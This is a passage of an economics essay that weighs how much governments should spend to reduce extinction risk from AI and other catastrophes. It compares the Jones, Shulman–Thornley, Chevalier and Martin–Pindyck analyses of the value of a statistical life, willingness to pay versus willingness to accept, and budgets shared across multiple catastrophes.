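Jones also draws a comparison with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so he suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile. Unlike most arguments about extinction, this one is based on a large cost that people actually accepted.

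However, Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that society would be willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent. It actually gave up a seventh of that. If that sacrifice had eliminated a 0.3 percent risk of death, each life saved would have cost about $1.1 million at today's incomes, far below any official VSL. On this reading, the pandemic is evidence against valuing a risk to the whole population at $10 million per life.

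The Covid-19 comparison is weak evidence in either direction because it leaves out the deaths that the sacrifice prevented. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, about 0.4 percent of the population, despite the precautions, so the mortality rate roughly measures the harm that people failed to prevent. Some of the lost output also came from disruption that nobody chose as a safety measure.

In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed at home during the pandemic were mainly protecting themselves, and that a government that pays for vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. If AI could cause extinction, a country that paid to prevent it would protect every other country as much as itself.

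### What $400 billion might buy

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley check whether a particular set of programmes against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters passes an ordinary cost-benefit test for the United States. They do not try to find the ideal level of spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their result covers disasters that leave survivors as well as extinction. Like Jones, they give no weight to future generations.

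Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these come to about 1.85 percent a decade. Shulman and Thornley project that the programmes they propose would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

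The rest is arithmetic. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points:

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> = $646 billion

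The benefit exceeds the cost by more than 50 percent, even though Shulman and Thornley chose unfavourable inputs. Their $7 million VSL was the bottom of the range that DOT published for 2021, and their 7 percent discount rate was the highest in official use. They also assumed that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. At DOT's current VSL of $14.2 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the same 181,500 lives are worth about $1.9 trillion. Before discounting, the implied cost per life saved is about $2.2 million, which would be unremarkable for a safety regulation.

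The 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk has much less support than the other inputs. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and their own best guess is five times higher. With their other assumptions unchanged, the programmes break even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so the verdict would change if the true cut were much more than a third smaller than they assume.

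Of the roughly $320 billion of spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance research. About $300 billion is for biological threats, including vaccine research and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. They argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid-19. The calculation for the whole package therefore gives little information about AI, but the AI part can be tested separately. If a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a global catastrophe is valued at $646 billion, $10 billion of AI research pays for itself if it lowers that chance by about 1 in 65,000.

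In Jones's baseline, the same $10 billion would fall far short of that. His assumptions imply that $400 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the cut that Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. The two papers use similar dollar values for a life and similar levels of risk, so most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much the spending reduces the risk. Neither paper has data on this. A reader who thinks that $10 billion of good research has even a small chance of preventing a disaster will find the spending easy to justify, but no VSL would justify it to someone who thinks the research is useless.

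### The price implied by asteroid defence

Chevalier, an economist at Yale, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, but she doubts that the VSL shows how much people are willing to pay to avoid extinction. Using it that way assumes that the loss from human extinction exactly equals the sum of the losses from individual deaths, and people's choices of jobs and cars don't reveal what they would pay to prevent extinction. She therefore looks at a threat to the whole species that governments already spend money on.

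In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier puts the total cost, generously, at $3 billion. She guesses that the programme has halved the risk, and counts ten years of benefits to match Jones's time horizon.

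Chevalier estimates the risk by adding two annual probabilities. The first is the chance that an asteroid big enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth, about 1 in 700,000. The second is the chance that an asteroid that could cause mass casualties locally hits the United States. Such asteroids hit the Earth with a probability of about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the United States covers about 2 percent of its surface. The sum is about 2.4 in a million a year. Halving it for ten years removes a total risk of 1.2 in 100,000, which she multiplies by the country's 340 million people to get about 4,100 expected lives saved. The implied value is around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for a life ten years from now.

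The estimate has a flaw, because it treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed all 340 million Americans. If such an impact killed a million people, halving the risk for ten years would save about five expected lives, against the 1,700 or so that Chevalier's sum includes. With only the civilisation-threatening impacts, the figure rises to about $1.2 million. The assumption that the programme halved the risk matters more:

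| Assumptions | Expected American lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's figures | 4,100 | $0.75 million |
| Civilisation-threatening impacts only, risk halved | 2,400 | $1.2 million |
| Civilisation-threatening impacts only, risk cut by a tenth | 490 | $6.2 million |

The last row is at least as plausible as the one above it. DART moved an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, and one large enough to end civilisation would be much harder to deflect. But Chevalier regards the reduction in risk as permanent, and counting more than ten years of it would lower the cost per life again.

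Even an accurate figure would be an implied cost per life saved, which can be far below what people are willing to pay, as it was for collapsible steering columns. Chevalier infers value from cost by assuming constant returns, meaning that NASA could have kept buying safety at the same price and chose to stop. But a second DART mission would probably achieve less than the first, and she acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value.

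The history of the asteroid programme supports Chevalier better than the division does. Congress left its own asteroid survey largely unfunded for years, although the public likes the idea of asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew poll, only 9 percent of American adults said that NASA should not work on it. Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may want protection but be unable to judge whether the government is buying enough of it when the probabilities are so small. Given the poll, the second explanation seems more likely for asteroids. It would apply even more strongly to AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion and voters cannot check it against a catalogue of known objects.

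### Who pays

In Jones's model, a representative person pays for safety and receives all the benefit. Chevalier points out that no real decision-maker is in this position, because each government decides for its own citizens while the protection reaches everyone. For example, the United States spends about $300 million a year on asteroid defence, and the European Union spends about half as much per person. Other countries spend almost nothing, although an asteroid could strike any of them.

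Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, so the United States would gain from spending the $400 billion even if no other country contributed. But free-riding could block more expensive programmes. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that also cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That cut is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would not pay for the programme alone. The European Union has about 450 million people, and by Chevalier's account European estimates of the VSL are about half the American ones, so the same cut is worth about $440 billion there. Together the two would gain slightly more than the programme costs, but each would be better off if the other paid a larger share, and the programme fails if they cannot agree on a split.

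Other countries can free-ride on safety research without undoing it. But if the United States instead reduced the danger by restricting AI development, Chevalier warns that other countries might respond by taking more risk, especially poorer ones with more to gain from quick growth. Americans would then lose the benefits of AI and gain less safety than the calculation assumed. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops, so this problem is hard to avoid by choosing the right kind of spending. Jones examined the choice between growth and safety in an earlier paper, and his spending model takes the arrival of AI as given.

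AI companies face the same incentives within a single country. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones describes their race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company expects the others to continue even if it stops, and believes it may be safer than they are, so it continues too. Jones has suggested taxing the specialised chips that AI systems run on and using the revenue for safety research. A national tax would make every company in that country contribute, but it would not apply to companies abroad.

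## Why the price fails when each person's risk is large

Jones's figure of $100,000 for removing a 1 percent risk comes from applying a price that economists observe for risks of around 1 in 10,000 to a risk a hundred times larger. This calculation assumes that people always pay twice as much for twice as much safety. They cannot, because their wealth is limited and each dollar they spend makes the remaining ones harder to give up. The error is usually small at 1 percent but large at 10 percent, and its direction depends on whether people pay to escape the danger or receive money for accepting it.

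### The VSL as a slope

Economists derive the VSL from a model that Jacques Drèze introduced in 1962 and Michael Jones-Lee in 1974. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, start with a person who has wealth *w* and survives the coming period with probability *s*. Being alive with that wealth gives utility, or well-being, of *u*(*w*). Dying gives *v*(*w*), which may be above zero if the person cares about leaving money to others. The person's expected utility is:

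*s* × *u*(*w*) + (1 − *s*) × *v*(*w*)

If the chance of survival rises slightly, expected utility rises by that change times the gap between *u*(*w*) and *v*(*w*). If the person gives up a little money, expected utility falls by that amount times the expected value of a dollar, which is an average of its value in life, *u*′(*w*), and its value in death, *v*′(*w*). The VSL is the rate of exchange at which the gain and the loss are equal:

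VSL = [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] ÷ [*s* × *u*′(*w*) + (1 − *s*) × *v*′(*w*)]

The value of a statistical life is the slope of a curve on a graph of wealth against the chance of survival. The curve joins all the combinations that a person finds equally good. It bends because buying safety leaves the person with less money and a better chance of survival, and both changes lower the amount they will pay for the next equal improvement. A poorer person has less to lose by dying and misses each dollar more, and a person who is more likely to live is more likely to need the money.

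Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated how quickly the price per unit of risk falls as the risk reduction grows, for a person with $60,000 (about the median yearly income of an American household) and a 1 percent risk of dying this year. At a VSL of $10 million, that person would pay $992 to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 and $9,210 to lower it by 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the VSL by the risk reduction gives $1,000 and $10,000, which is close enough for EPA's rules because they seldom change anyone's annual risk by more than 1 in 1,000. To remove the whole 1 percent risk, the person would pay $48,600, but multiplication gives $100,000, which is more than the person has.

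Hammitt finds even $48,600 implausible, since households with about that income spend $54,000 a year in total, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. He repeated the calculation with a VSL that falls much faster as wealth declines, using a rate at the high end of existing estimates, and still got $31,100. Some applied work already makes this kind of correction. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the VSL because annual risks of death in its model change by nearly 1 in 100.

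### From 1 percent to certain death

People might pay for protection against a single great danger out of the resources of a whole lifetime. Suppose a person has lifetime wealth of $1.5 million, which is about 27 years of the average American's consumption, and a VSL of $10 million at zero risk. Death has a utility of zero, and relative risk aversion (η) is 2, so halving the person's wealth makes a dollar four times as valuable. With wealth in millions of dollars, these assumptions give the utility function:

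*u*(*w*) = 5.11 − 1/*w*

The most the person would pay to remove a risk *p* is the sum *m* that makes safety with less money exactly as good as danger with all of it:

*u*(*w* − *m*) = (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*)

The solution, as a share of wealth, is:

*m*/*w* = 1 − 1/(1 + 6.67*p*)

The 6.67 is the VSL divided by wealth. To find the least the person would take for accepting the same risk, the money goes on the other side of the bargain. The sum *C* has to make danger with more money as good as safety without it:

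(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* + *C*) = *u*(*w*)

| Risk of death | VSL times risk | Most the person would pay | Least the person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $94,000 | $108,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $375,000 | $811,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $600,000 | $4.3 million |
| 13% | $1.3 million | $696,000 | $390 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $1.3 million | No sum is enough |

At a 1 percent risk of death, Jones's figure of $100,000 lies between the two correct answers and is within about 8 percent of each. When death is certain, multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk gives nearly seven times the person's entire wealth. In the model, the person would pay $1.3 million to survive and keep about $196,000, because living on less would be worse than death, though a real person might well pay the rest too.

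The 1 percent result depends on being able to spread the payment over a lifetime. *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) instead takes the whole payment out of a single year's consumption. For a mortality rate of 0.81 percent, it assumes that victims lose an average of 14.5 years of life, each worth six times annual consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives a payment of 70.5 percent of the year's consumption. With η at 2, the payment falls to 41.3 percent, so simple multiplication gives a figure that is far too high, even for a risk of less than 1 percent, if people have to pay within a year. Hall and his colleagues note that a country could also cut investment and spread the loss over time, which would probably give a figure between the two.

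Compensation rises so steeply because money can raise the utility of a person with these preferences only by a limited amount. Utility starts at 4.44 and can never exceed 5.11, so even unlimited wealth would make life only 15 percent better. Above a risk of about 13 percent, no amount of money can make up for the chance of dying.

The 13 percent limit depends on the value of η, which is assumed, not measured. With η at 3 and the same wealth and VSL, the limit drops to about 7 percent. With η at 1, utility rises without bound as wealth grows, so enough money could compensate the person for any risk short of certain death. But the sum required becomes absurd, rising from about $1.6 million for a 10 percent risk to $1.2 billion for a 50 percent risk. The amount the person would pay to remove a risk changes much less. For a 10 percent risk, it is $730,000 with η at 1, compared with $600,000 in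 the table.

### A risk that people did not choose

An AI developer that creates a risk of extinction exposes people who never agreed to it. Economists could value that exposure by what people would pay to stop the developer or by what they would accept as compensation for letting it continue. Hammitt and Treich distinguish the same two measures for an existing risk: what people would pay to reduce it and what they would accept to go without the reduction. In the worked example, where the choice is between a risk and complete safety, people would pay as much to prevent a new risk as to remove an existing one, and they would require as much compensation to accept the new risk as to keep the existing one. The value therefore depends on whether people have a right to be safe or have to buy their safety, not on whether the danger is old or new.

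Willingness to accept fits the developer's decision better than willingness to pay. Asking people what they would pay to stop the developer assumes that it is entitled to endanger them unless they can afford to buy it off. The workers whose wages are the main evidence for the VSL could have turned down the dangerous job but took it for the extra pay, whereas people exposed to a risk from AI are offered neither payment nor a chance to refuse.

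Willingness to pay is more useful to a government deciding how much tax money to spend on a danger that will exist anyway, perhaps because foreign companies are creating it. Its citizens might demand $4.3 million each to live with a 10 percent risk, but they do not have $4.3 million each to spend on removing it, and what a whole society can pay is even more limited. The choice of measure hardly affects Jones's case at a 1 percent risk, where compensation is about 15 percent higher than payment. Compensation is more than twice as high as payment at 5 percent and seven times as high at 10 percent.

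The compensation people require depends on how much they know about who is in danger. If a project exposes two people to a 5 percent risk each, they will accept a total of $1.6 million. If they learn that one of them faces the whole 10 percent and the other faces nothing, the total rises to $4.3 million, although the expected number of deaths is the same. In 1978 John Broome described the extreme case, a project that is certain to kill one person. People might accept a finite sum while nobody knows who will die, but no sum would satisfy the victim once the name is known. Hammitt and Treich show that compensation can depend on this knowledge even when no one is certain to die, and that the problem comes from adding up money instead of well-being. In their example, disclosing who is at risk leaves total expected utility unchanged but can make a project fail a cost-benefit test.

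### Dead anyway

The VSL formula seems to contradict the limit on what people can pay, because the VSL rises with the risk of death if a dollar is worth more to the living than to the dead. A higher risk lowers the expected value of a dollar, which is the denominator of the formula. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this increase in the VSL the dead-anyway effect. For example, a person with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure, because the money will probably be of no use otherwise. They also describe an opposing high-payment effect. When one person has to pay for a large reduction in risk, each payment leaves that person poorer and less willing to make another.

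Their own example shows both effects. A person has wealth of 50, and their utility from wealth *w* is 10 + 5 ln(*w*) if alive and ln(*w*) if dead. They face a 25 percent risk of death and would pay up to 15.7, almost a third of their wealth, to lower it to 18.75 percent. The VSL formula gives a price per statistical life of about 256 at zero risk and 321 at a risk of 25 percent, so the dead-anyway effect raises the price by a quarter. Multiplying 321 by the reduction in risk gives 20, but the person would pay only 15.7, mainly because of the high-payment effect.

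Either effect can be stronger. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare a risk of one expected death that falls on a single person with the same total risk shared by 100 people. With their utility function, cutting the risk by a quarter is worth about 48 to the single person and 64 to the hundred people together, because the single person runs short of money. Cutting it by a tenth is worth about 42 to the single person and only 26 to the hundred, because the single person will probably not live to use the money and is willing to give up more of it.

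They also imagine a community that pays $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death from a nearby toxic waste dump, which implies a VSL of $10 million. They write that a typical resident who faced the whole 10 percent risk alone would hardly spend $1 million to remove it. The person in the worked example, who has the same implied VSL, would pay $600,000.

Pratt and Zeckhauser do not think governments should pay the higher price that people in great danger would pay for themselves. A dying patient gives up little by spending his money, because he is unlikely to live to use it, but public money comes from taxpayers, most of whom will. If everyone were equally wealthy, people who did not yet know their own risk would agree to spend each dollar where it prevents the most deaths. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore adjust each person's willingness to pay to remove the dead-anyway effect. Their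 argument relies on taxpayers being safer than the people they protect, and nobody is safer when the risk is extinction.

### Insurance and heirs

The dead-anyway effect also assumes that people cannot use insurance to move money between life and death. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, worked out what happens when they can. Someone with no heirs can exchange $1 million in savings for an annuity, a contract that pays only if the buyer survives. If the chance of survival is 50 percent, a fair annuity pays $2 million. The buyer leaves no unused money at death, so the dead-anyway effect disappears. The VSL still rises with risk, because a fair annuity pays each survivor more when the danger is greater, and people who will be richer if they survive are more willing to give up money for safety.

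For people with heirs, the effect can reverse. A young parent's main asset may be future earnings, which disappear if the parent dies. Without life insurance, an extra dollar would be worth more to the family after the parent's death than it is to the parent now, so a higher risk makes money more valuable and lowers the VSL. Even with fair life insurance, a higher risk makes the policy more expensive, which leaves the parent poorer and less willing to pay for safety. The evidence does not show which case is more common. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 survey in which most comparisons showed higher bids at lower starting risks, the opposite of what the dead-anyway effect predicts.

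The correction matters for ordinary dangers such as cancer or road accidents, but much less for extinction, which would leave no heirs and no insurer to pay them. Money then has no value after death, as in the worked example, so the simple form of the dead-anyway effect applies.

### What large risks do to survey results

Researchers would like to use larger risks in surveys because respondents have trouble with tiny ones. In a review of 405 VSL studies, fewer than 20 percent found even a weak link between the size of the risk reduction and what people said they would pay. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, tested whether a survey could offer larger reductions and still recover the correct VSL. They had no suitable survey data, so they simulated the answers of 5,000 invented people and repeated the simulation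 1,000 times. Each person could pay to lower the chance of getting cancer, its severity or the chance of dying from it.

For small reductions, the standard method of dividing payment by risk reduction was nearly accurate. For large ones, such as cutting a 2.5 percent chance of cancer by about 1 percentage point, together with large improvements in survival and severity, it understated the true VSL by 37 percent with η at 1 and by 30 percent with η at 0.6. The same error occurs in the worked example, where dividing $600,000 by 10 percent gives $6 million, 40 percent below the true $10 million. Estimates of the cost of extinction risk do the reverse calculation, applying the price of a small risk to a large one, and so overstate what people would pay to remove it.

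Herrera-Araujo and colleagues also derived a correction. It estimates the price of a very small reduction in risk from how each person's payment varies with income and starting risk, and it recovered the true VSL in the simulations. But the simulated people were designed to follow the theory. The three economists acknowledge that whether real people would give up large shares of their income for safety is an empirical question. The worked example's figures for 10 percent and above are therefore model predictions, supported by much less evidence than the VSL itself.

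### A higher price within a fixed budget

Russian roulette shows how the price of safety can rise with danger while the total payment stays limited. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that people tend to value removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun more than removing one of four, although a rational player without heirs should pay more in the second case. The person in the worked example has a VSL of $12 million with one bullet in the gun and $30 million with four. Removing one bullet lowers the risk by a sixth either way, so multiplying the VSL by the reduction in risk gives $2 million and $5 million. But the person would pay only about $790,000 to remove the only bullet and $1.03 million to remove one of four, and would never pay more than the $1.5 million they have.

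A high VSL is consistent with a much lower average payment for removing a large risk, because the VSL is based on what a person would pay for the first small reduction, before spending anything on safety. At a 50 percent risk of death, the person would pay about $2,000 to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, twice as much as at almost no risk. Removing the whole 50 percent would be worth about $1.15 million to them, an average of only $2.3 million per statistical life, because paying for it would use up most of their wealth.

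Whether multiplication fails therefore depends more on the size of the change in risk than on the size of the risk itself. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would cut each American's risk by only about 0.055 percentage points. Using their estimate of the total risk, the person in the worked example would pay about $5,530 for that reduction, and multiplying the reduction by $10 million gives $5,500. Even if the starting risk were 10 percent, the person would pay about $6,100. An individual's limited wealth is a reason to reject the ordinary VSL for valuing the removal of a 10 percent risk, or for deciding how much a developer would owe the people it exposes to one, but not for valuing a programme that removes only a small part of the danger.

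## Why the sums fail when the whole population is at risk

When one person is in great danger, other people can help to pay for that person's safety. Raising $10 million to save one American would cost each of the country's 340 million people about 3 cents. If all 340 million are in danger, nobody else is left to share the bill, and the same price per life comes to:

$10 million × 340 million = $3.4 quadrillion

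At $10 million a life, the total for all Americans equals about 118 years of the country's output, with GDP at $85,000 a head. Gilson uses a more recent total GDP of $31 trillion, which reduces this to about 110 years. A smaller country with the same income per head and VSL would get much the same result, because each person adds $10 million to the total and $85,000 to the annual output available to pay it.

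Americans could not pay $3.4 quadrillion, but $10 million per statistical life may still be the right price for a small change in risk. At that price, a measure that cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 a person, or $340 billion in all. That is 1.2 percent of one year's GDP, which Americans could afford. A cut of 10 percentage points would be worth $340 trillion, more than they could pay in a decade even if they consumed nothing.

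A society also has fewer ways to raise money than an individual does. Someone who needs money for safety can sell a house or borrow against future earnings, because somebody else will buy or lend. A country as a whole can sell or borrow only abroad, and humanity as a whole can do neither. Whatever the world spends on safety this decade must come from this decade's output, so people must consume or invest less. Very large programmes therefore make everyone poorer at once, which changes what the next programme is worth.

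### Two catastrophes and one budget

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) worked out what this means for a society that faces several dangers. Their simplest example has two dates. Two catastrophes will certainly strike at the later date unless society averts them, and each one halves consumption. Consumption starts at 1 and will later be 0.25 if society averts neither catastrophe, 0.5 if it averts one, and 1 if it averts both.

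Relative risk aversion (η) is 2, which gives a utility of −1/*C* from consumption *C*. Welfare is the sum of utility at the two dates, without discounting. If society does nothing, welfare is:

−1/1 − 1/0.25 = −5

Society pays for protection by giving up the same fraction of consumption, *w*, at both dates. The most it would pay is the fraction that brings welfare back down to −5. For one catastrophe, that means:

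−(1 + 2)/(1 − *w*) = −5, so *w* = 40%

For both:

−(1 + 1)/(1 − *w*) = −5, so *w* = 60%

Averting either catastrophe alone is worth 40 percent of consumption, but averting both is worth 60 percent, less than the 80 percent found by adding the two values. After giving up 40 percent to avert one catastrophe, a society has 60 percent left and would give up only a third of that to avert the other.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe actually costs 35 percent of consumption. An ordinary cost-benefit test approves both projects, since each is worth 40 percent. Comparing welfare directly gives a different answer:

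| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society should avert exactly one of the two catastrophes. Averting the other as well would cost 35 percent of the remaining consumption but be worth only 33 percent of it. Averting both is still better than doing nothing, so an analyst who compared only those two options would wrongly approve averting both.

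### Other threats in the background

Society would pay 40 percent of consumption to avert one of the two catastrophes in the example, but only 33 percent if it were the only one. The other catastrophe, which economists call a background risk, leaves people with less to lose, so averting the first saves 0.25 units of later consumption instead of 0.5. But it also makes people poorer, so each unit saved matters more. With η at 2, the second effect is stronger, because going from 0.25 to 0.5 raises utility by 2, while going from 0.5 to 1 raises it by only 1.

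This result depends on η being above 1. When η equals 1, the two effects cancel out, and society can judge each project separately by comparing its cost with its benefit. Martin and Pindyck assume higher values because research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts η between 2 and 5.

Extinction differs from other background risks because it leaves no one alive to be poorer. Suppose, in the same example, that a single catastrophe will halve later consumption, but there is a 50 percent chance that humanity dies out first, whatever society does. Society would then pay 25 percent of consumption to avert the catastrophe, instead of 33 percent, because it may not survive to benefit. A high risk of extinction from AI would therefore be a reason to spend less on preventing later economic disasters, whereas a high risk of a deep depression would be a reason to spend more.

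### Why society cannot rank threats one at a time

Martin and Pindyck argue that a government with a list of dangers would be mistaken to deal with the worst one first, then the next worst, and stop when the next project no longer seems worthwhile, even though this approach is intuitive and plausible.

In their full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can happen repeatedly. Each threat has a benefit *B* and a cost *K*, both measured in utility. With *w* for the most society would pay to avert the threat and τ for what averting it costs, both as permanent shares of consumption, they are:

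*B* = (1 − *w*)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1

The benefits of different projects add up, while their costs multiply. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of:

(1 + the sum of all *B*) ÷ (the product of all 1 + *K*)

With η at 2 this score is easy to interpret, because a score of 1.2 is as good as a permanent 20 percent rise in consumption. In one of their examples, averting the first of three threats is worth 50 percent of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting the second or third is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. The scores are:

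| Threats averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Second only, or third only | 1.28 |
| First only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| First and second, or first and third | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |

A government that chooses one project at a time averts the first threat, then the second, and stops because averting the third as well would lower the score. It never considers the best choice, which is to avert the second and third threats but not the first. Once society has averted those two, averting the first costs 33 percent of the remaining consumption and is worth only 31 percent.

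A large project can also rule out a smaller one that would be well worth its cost on its own. In one case with η at 3, averting the first threat is worth 60 percent of consumption and costs 20 percent. Averting the second is worth 20 percent and costs 10 percent. Once society has paid for the larger project, the smaller one is worth only about 4 percent of the remaining consumption, which is less than its cost.

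Many small projects together cause the same difficulty. If society faces many threats that are each worth 2 percent of consumption to avert and cost 1.5 percent, it should avert 17 of them when η is 2 but only 6 when η is 4. Averting 17 would cost about 23 percent of its consumption.

Martin and Pindyck applied the method to seven real threats: a major epidemic, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With η at 2, the values of averting each threat, taken separately, add up to 46 percent of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth 34 percent. The best policy then averts five and leaves out climate and earthquakes. With η at 4, the best policy averts the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck describe many of the inputs as speculative, so these lists are not policy advice. But each of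 the seven projects passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at both values of η, and changing η alone can still change which ones the best policy includes.

The method depends on measuring costs and benefits as changes in the level of consumption. If costs and benefits changed the growth rate of consumption instead, the ordinary test would work for each project separately. Martin and Pindyck think that is a much less reasonable way to describe costs.

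### When a programme is small enough to judge alone

The seven threats don't include AI, but the same reasoning applies to spending on AI safety. With η at 2, giving up 8 percent of consumption makes each remaining dollar about 18 percent more valuable, so every other project needs correspondingly larger benefits to justify its cost. Giving up a third of 1 percent raises the value of each dollar by less than 1 percent.

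Spending about 8 percent of GDP on AI safety, the average in Jones's simulations, would therefore affect what society should spend on pandemics or climate change. His model accounts for people becoming poorer as they pay for AI safety, but not for other large programmes they may have to pay for at the same time. His later suggestion of $100 billion a year is small enough to evaluate separately, as is the package of about $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose.

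Most real programmes would also lower the chance of a catastrophe without eliminating it. In the full model, as for an individual, the first reductions are worth more than a proportional share of the total. If eliminating a threat is worth 40 percent of consumption and η is 2, halving its likelihood is worth 25 percent, compared with a proportional share of 20 percent. Lowering its likelihood by a hundredth is worth 0.66 percent, compared with a proportional share of 0.4 percent.

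### Counting deaths as lost consumption

The 2015 model includes only lost consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) adds disasters that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 was close to such a disaster, since it killed 4 to 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on survivors' consumption.

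Martin and Pindyck could not set the consumption of the dead to zero. With η above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so any chance of death would be infinitely bad. They used the VSL to decide how bad death is instead. Most studies put the VSL at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck chose 7.

When η is 2, a living person with consumption of 1 has a utility of −1. Near that level, a small loss of consumption lowers utility by the same amount, so a VSL of seven times consumption means that death lowers utility by 7, to −8. A living person with consumption of one-eighth would also have a utility of −8, so in this model death is as bad as losing 87.5 percent of consumption.

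If a disaster kills 5 percent of people, average utility is:

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−8) = −1.35

Everyone would have the same utility with consumption of 1/1.35, or 0.74. A disaster that kills one person in twenty is thus as bad as a 26 percent fall in consumption for everyone. The same method gives these results for other death tolls:

| Share of people killed | Equivalent fall in consumption, η = 2 | Equivalent fall in consumption, η = 4 |
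|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 50% | 78% | 56% |
| 100% | 88% | 64% |

### What preventing pandemics is worth

In the published abstract, Martin and Pindyck put the value of avoiding major pandemics at 10 percent or more of annual consumption. Their July 2020 draft gives two estimates, both with η set to 3. In the first, which roughly matches the past century, a pandemic arrives every fifty years on average and kills about 4 percent of people. Society would permanently give up about 10 percent of its consumption to end that threat. In the second, pandemics arrive twice as often, and society would give up 18 percent.

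These figures include the effect of background risk, here the threat of severe economic contractions. Without that threat, the same formula gives about 6 and 11 percent. The values are not additive here either. In the lower-risk case, ending pandemics alone is worth about 10 percent of consumption and ending contractions alone about 24 percent, but ending both is worth only about 29 percent.

The estimates also depend heavily on the VSL. Lowering it from seven to three times lifetime consumption roughly halves them. Even with a VSL of two or three times lifetime consumption, Martin and Pindyck find that avoiding pandemics is worth 4 to 9 percent of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, was about $8 billion that year. Martin and Pindyck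 cite several studies concluding that governments could greatly reduce the risk for far less than the reduction is worth. The case for spending more on pandemics therefore does not depend on a high VSL.

Martin and Pindyck calculate that multiplying their VSL by the American population gives a total of about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times their estimate of the present value of American GDP over the next forty years. They acknowledge that adding up individual values in this way overstates what society would pay to save large numbers of lives. They use the VSL only to set the cost of a single death, and argue that this is appropriate because even a severe pandemic gives each person a small chance of dying, but that argument does not apply to an event that kills everyone.

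### When nobody survives

At 100 percent deaths, the formula equates extinction with an 88 percent fall in everyone's consumption, which would leave the average American about $7,000 a year. But people living on $7,000 a year could still raise children, and they or their descendants could become rich again. Extinction would rule out any recovery and prevent anyone else from being born.

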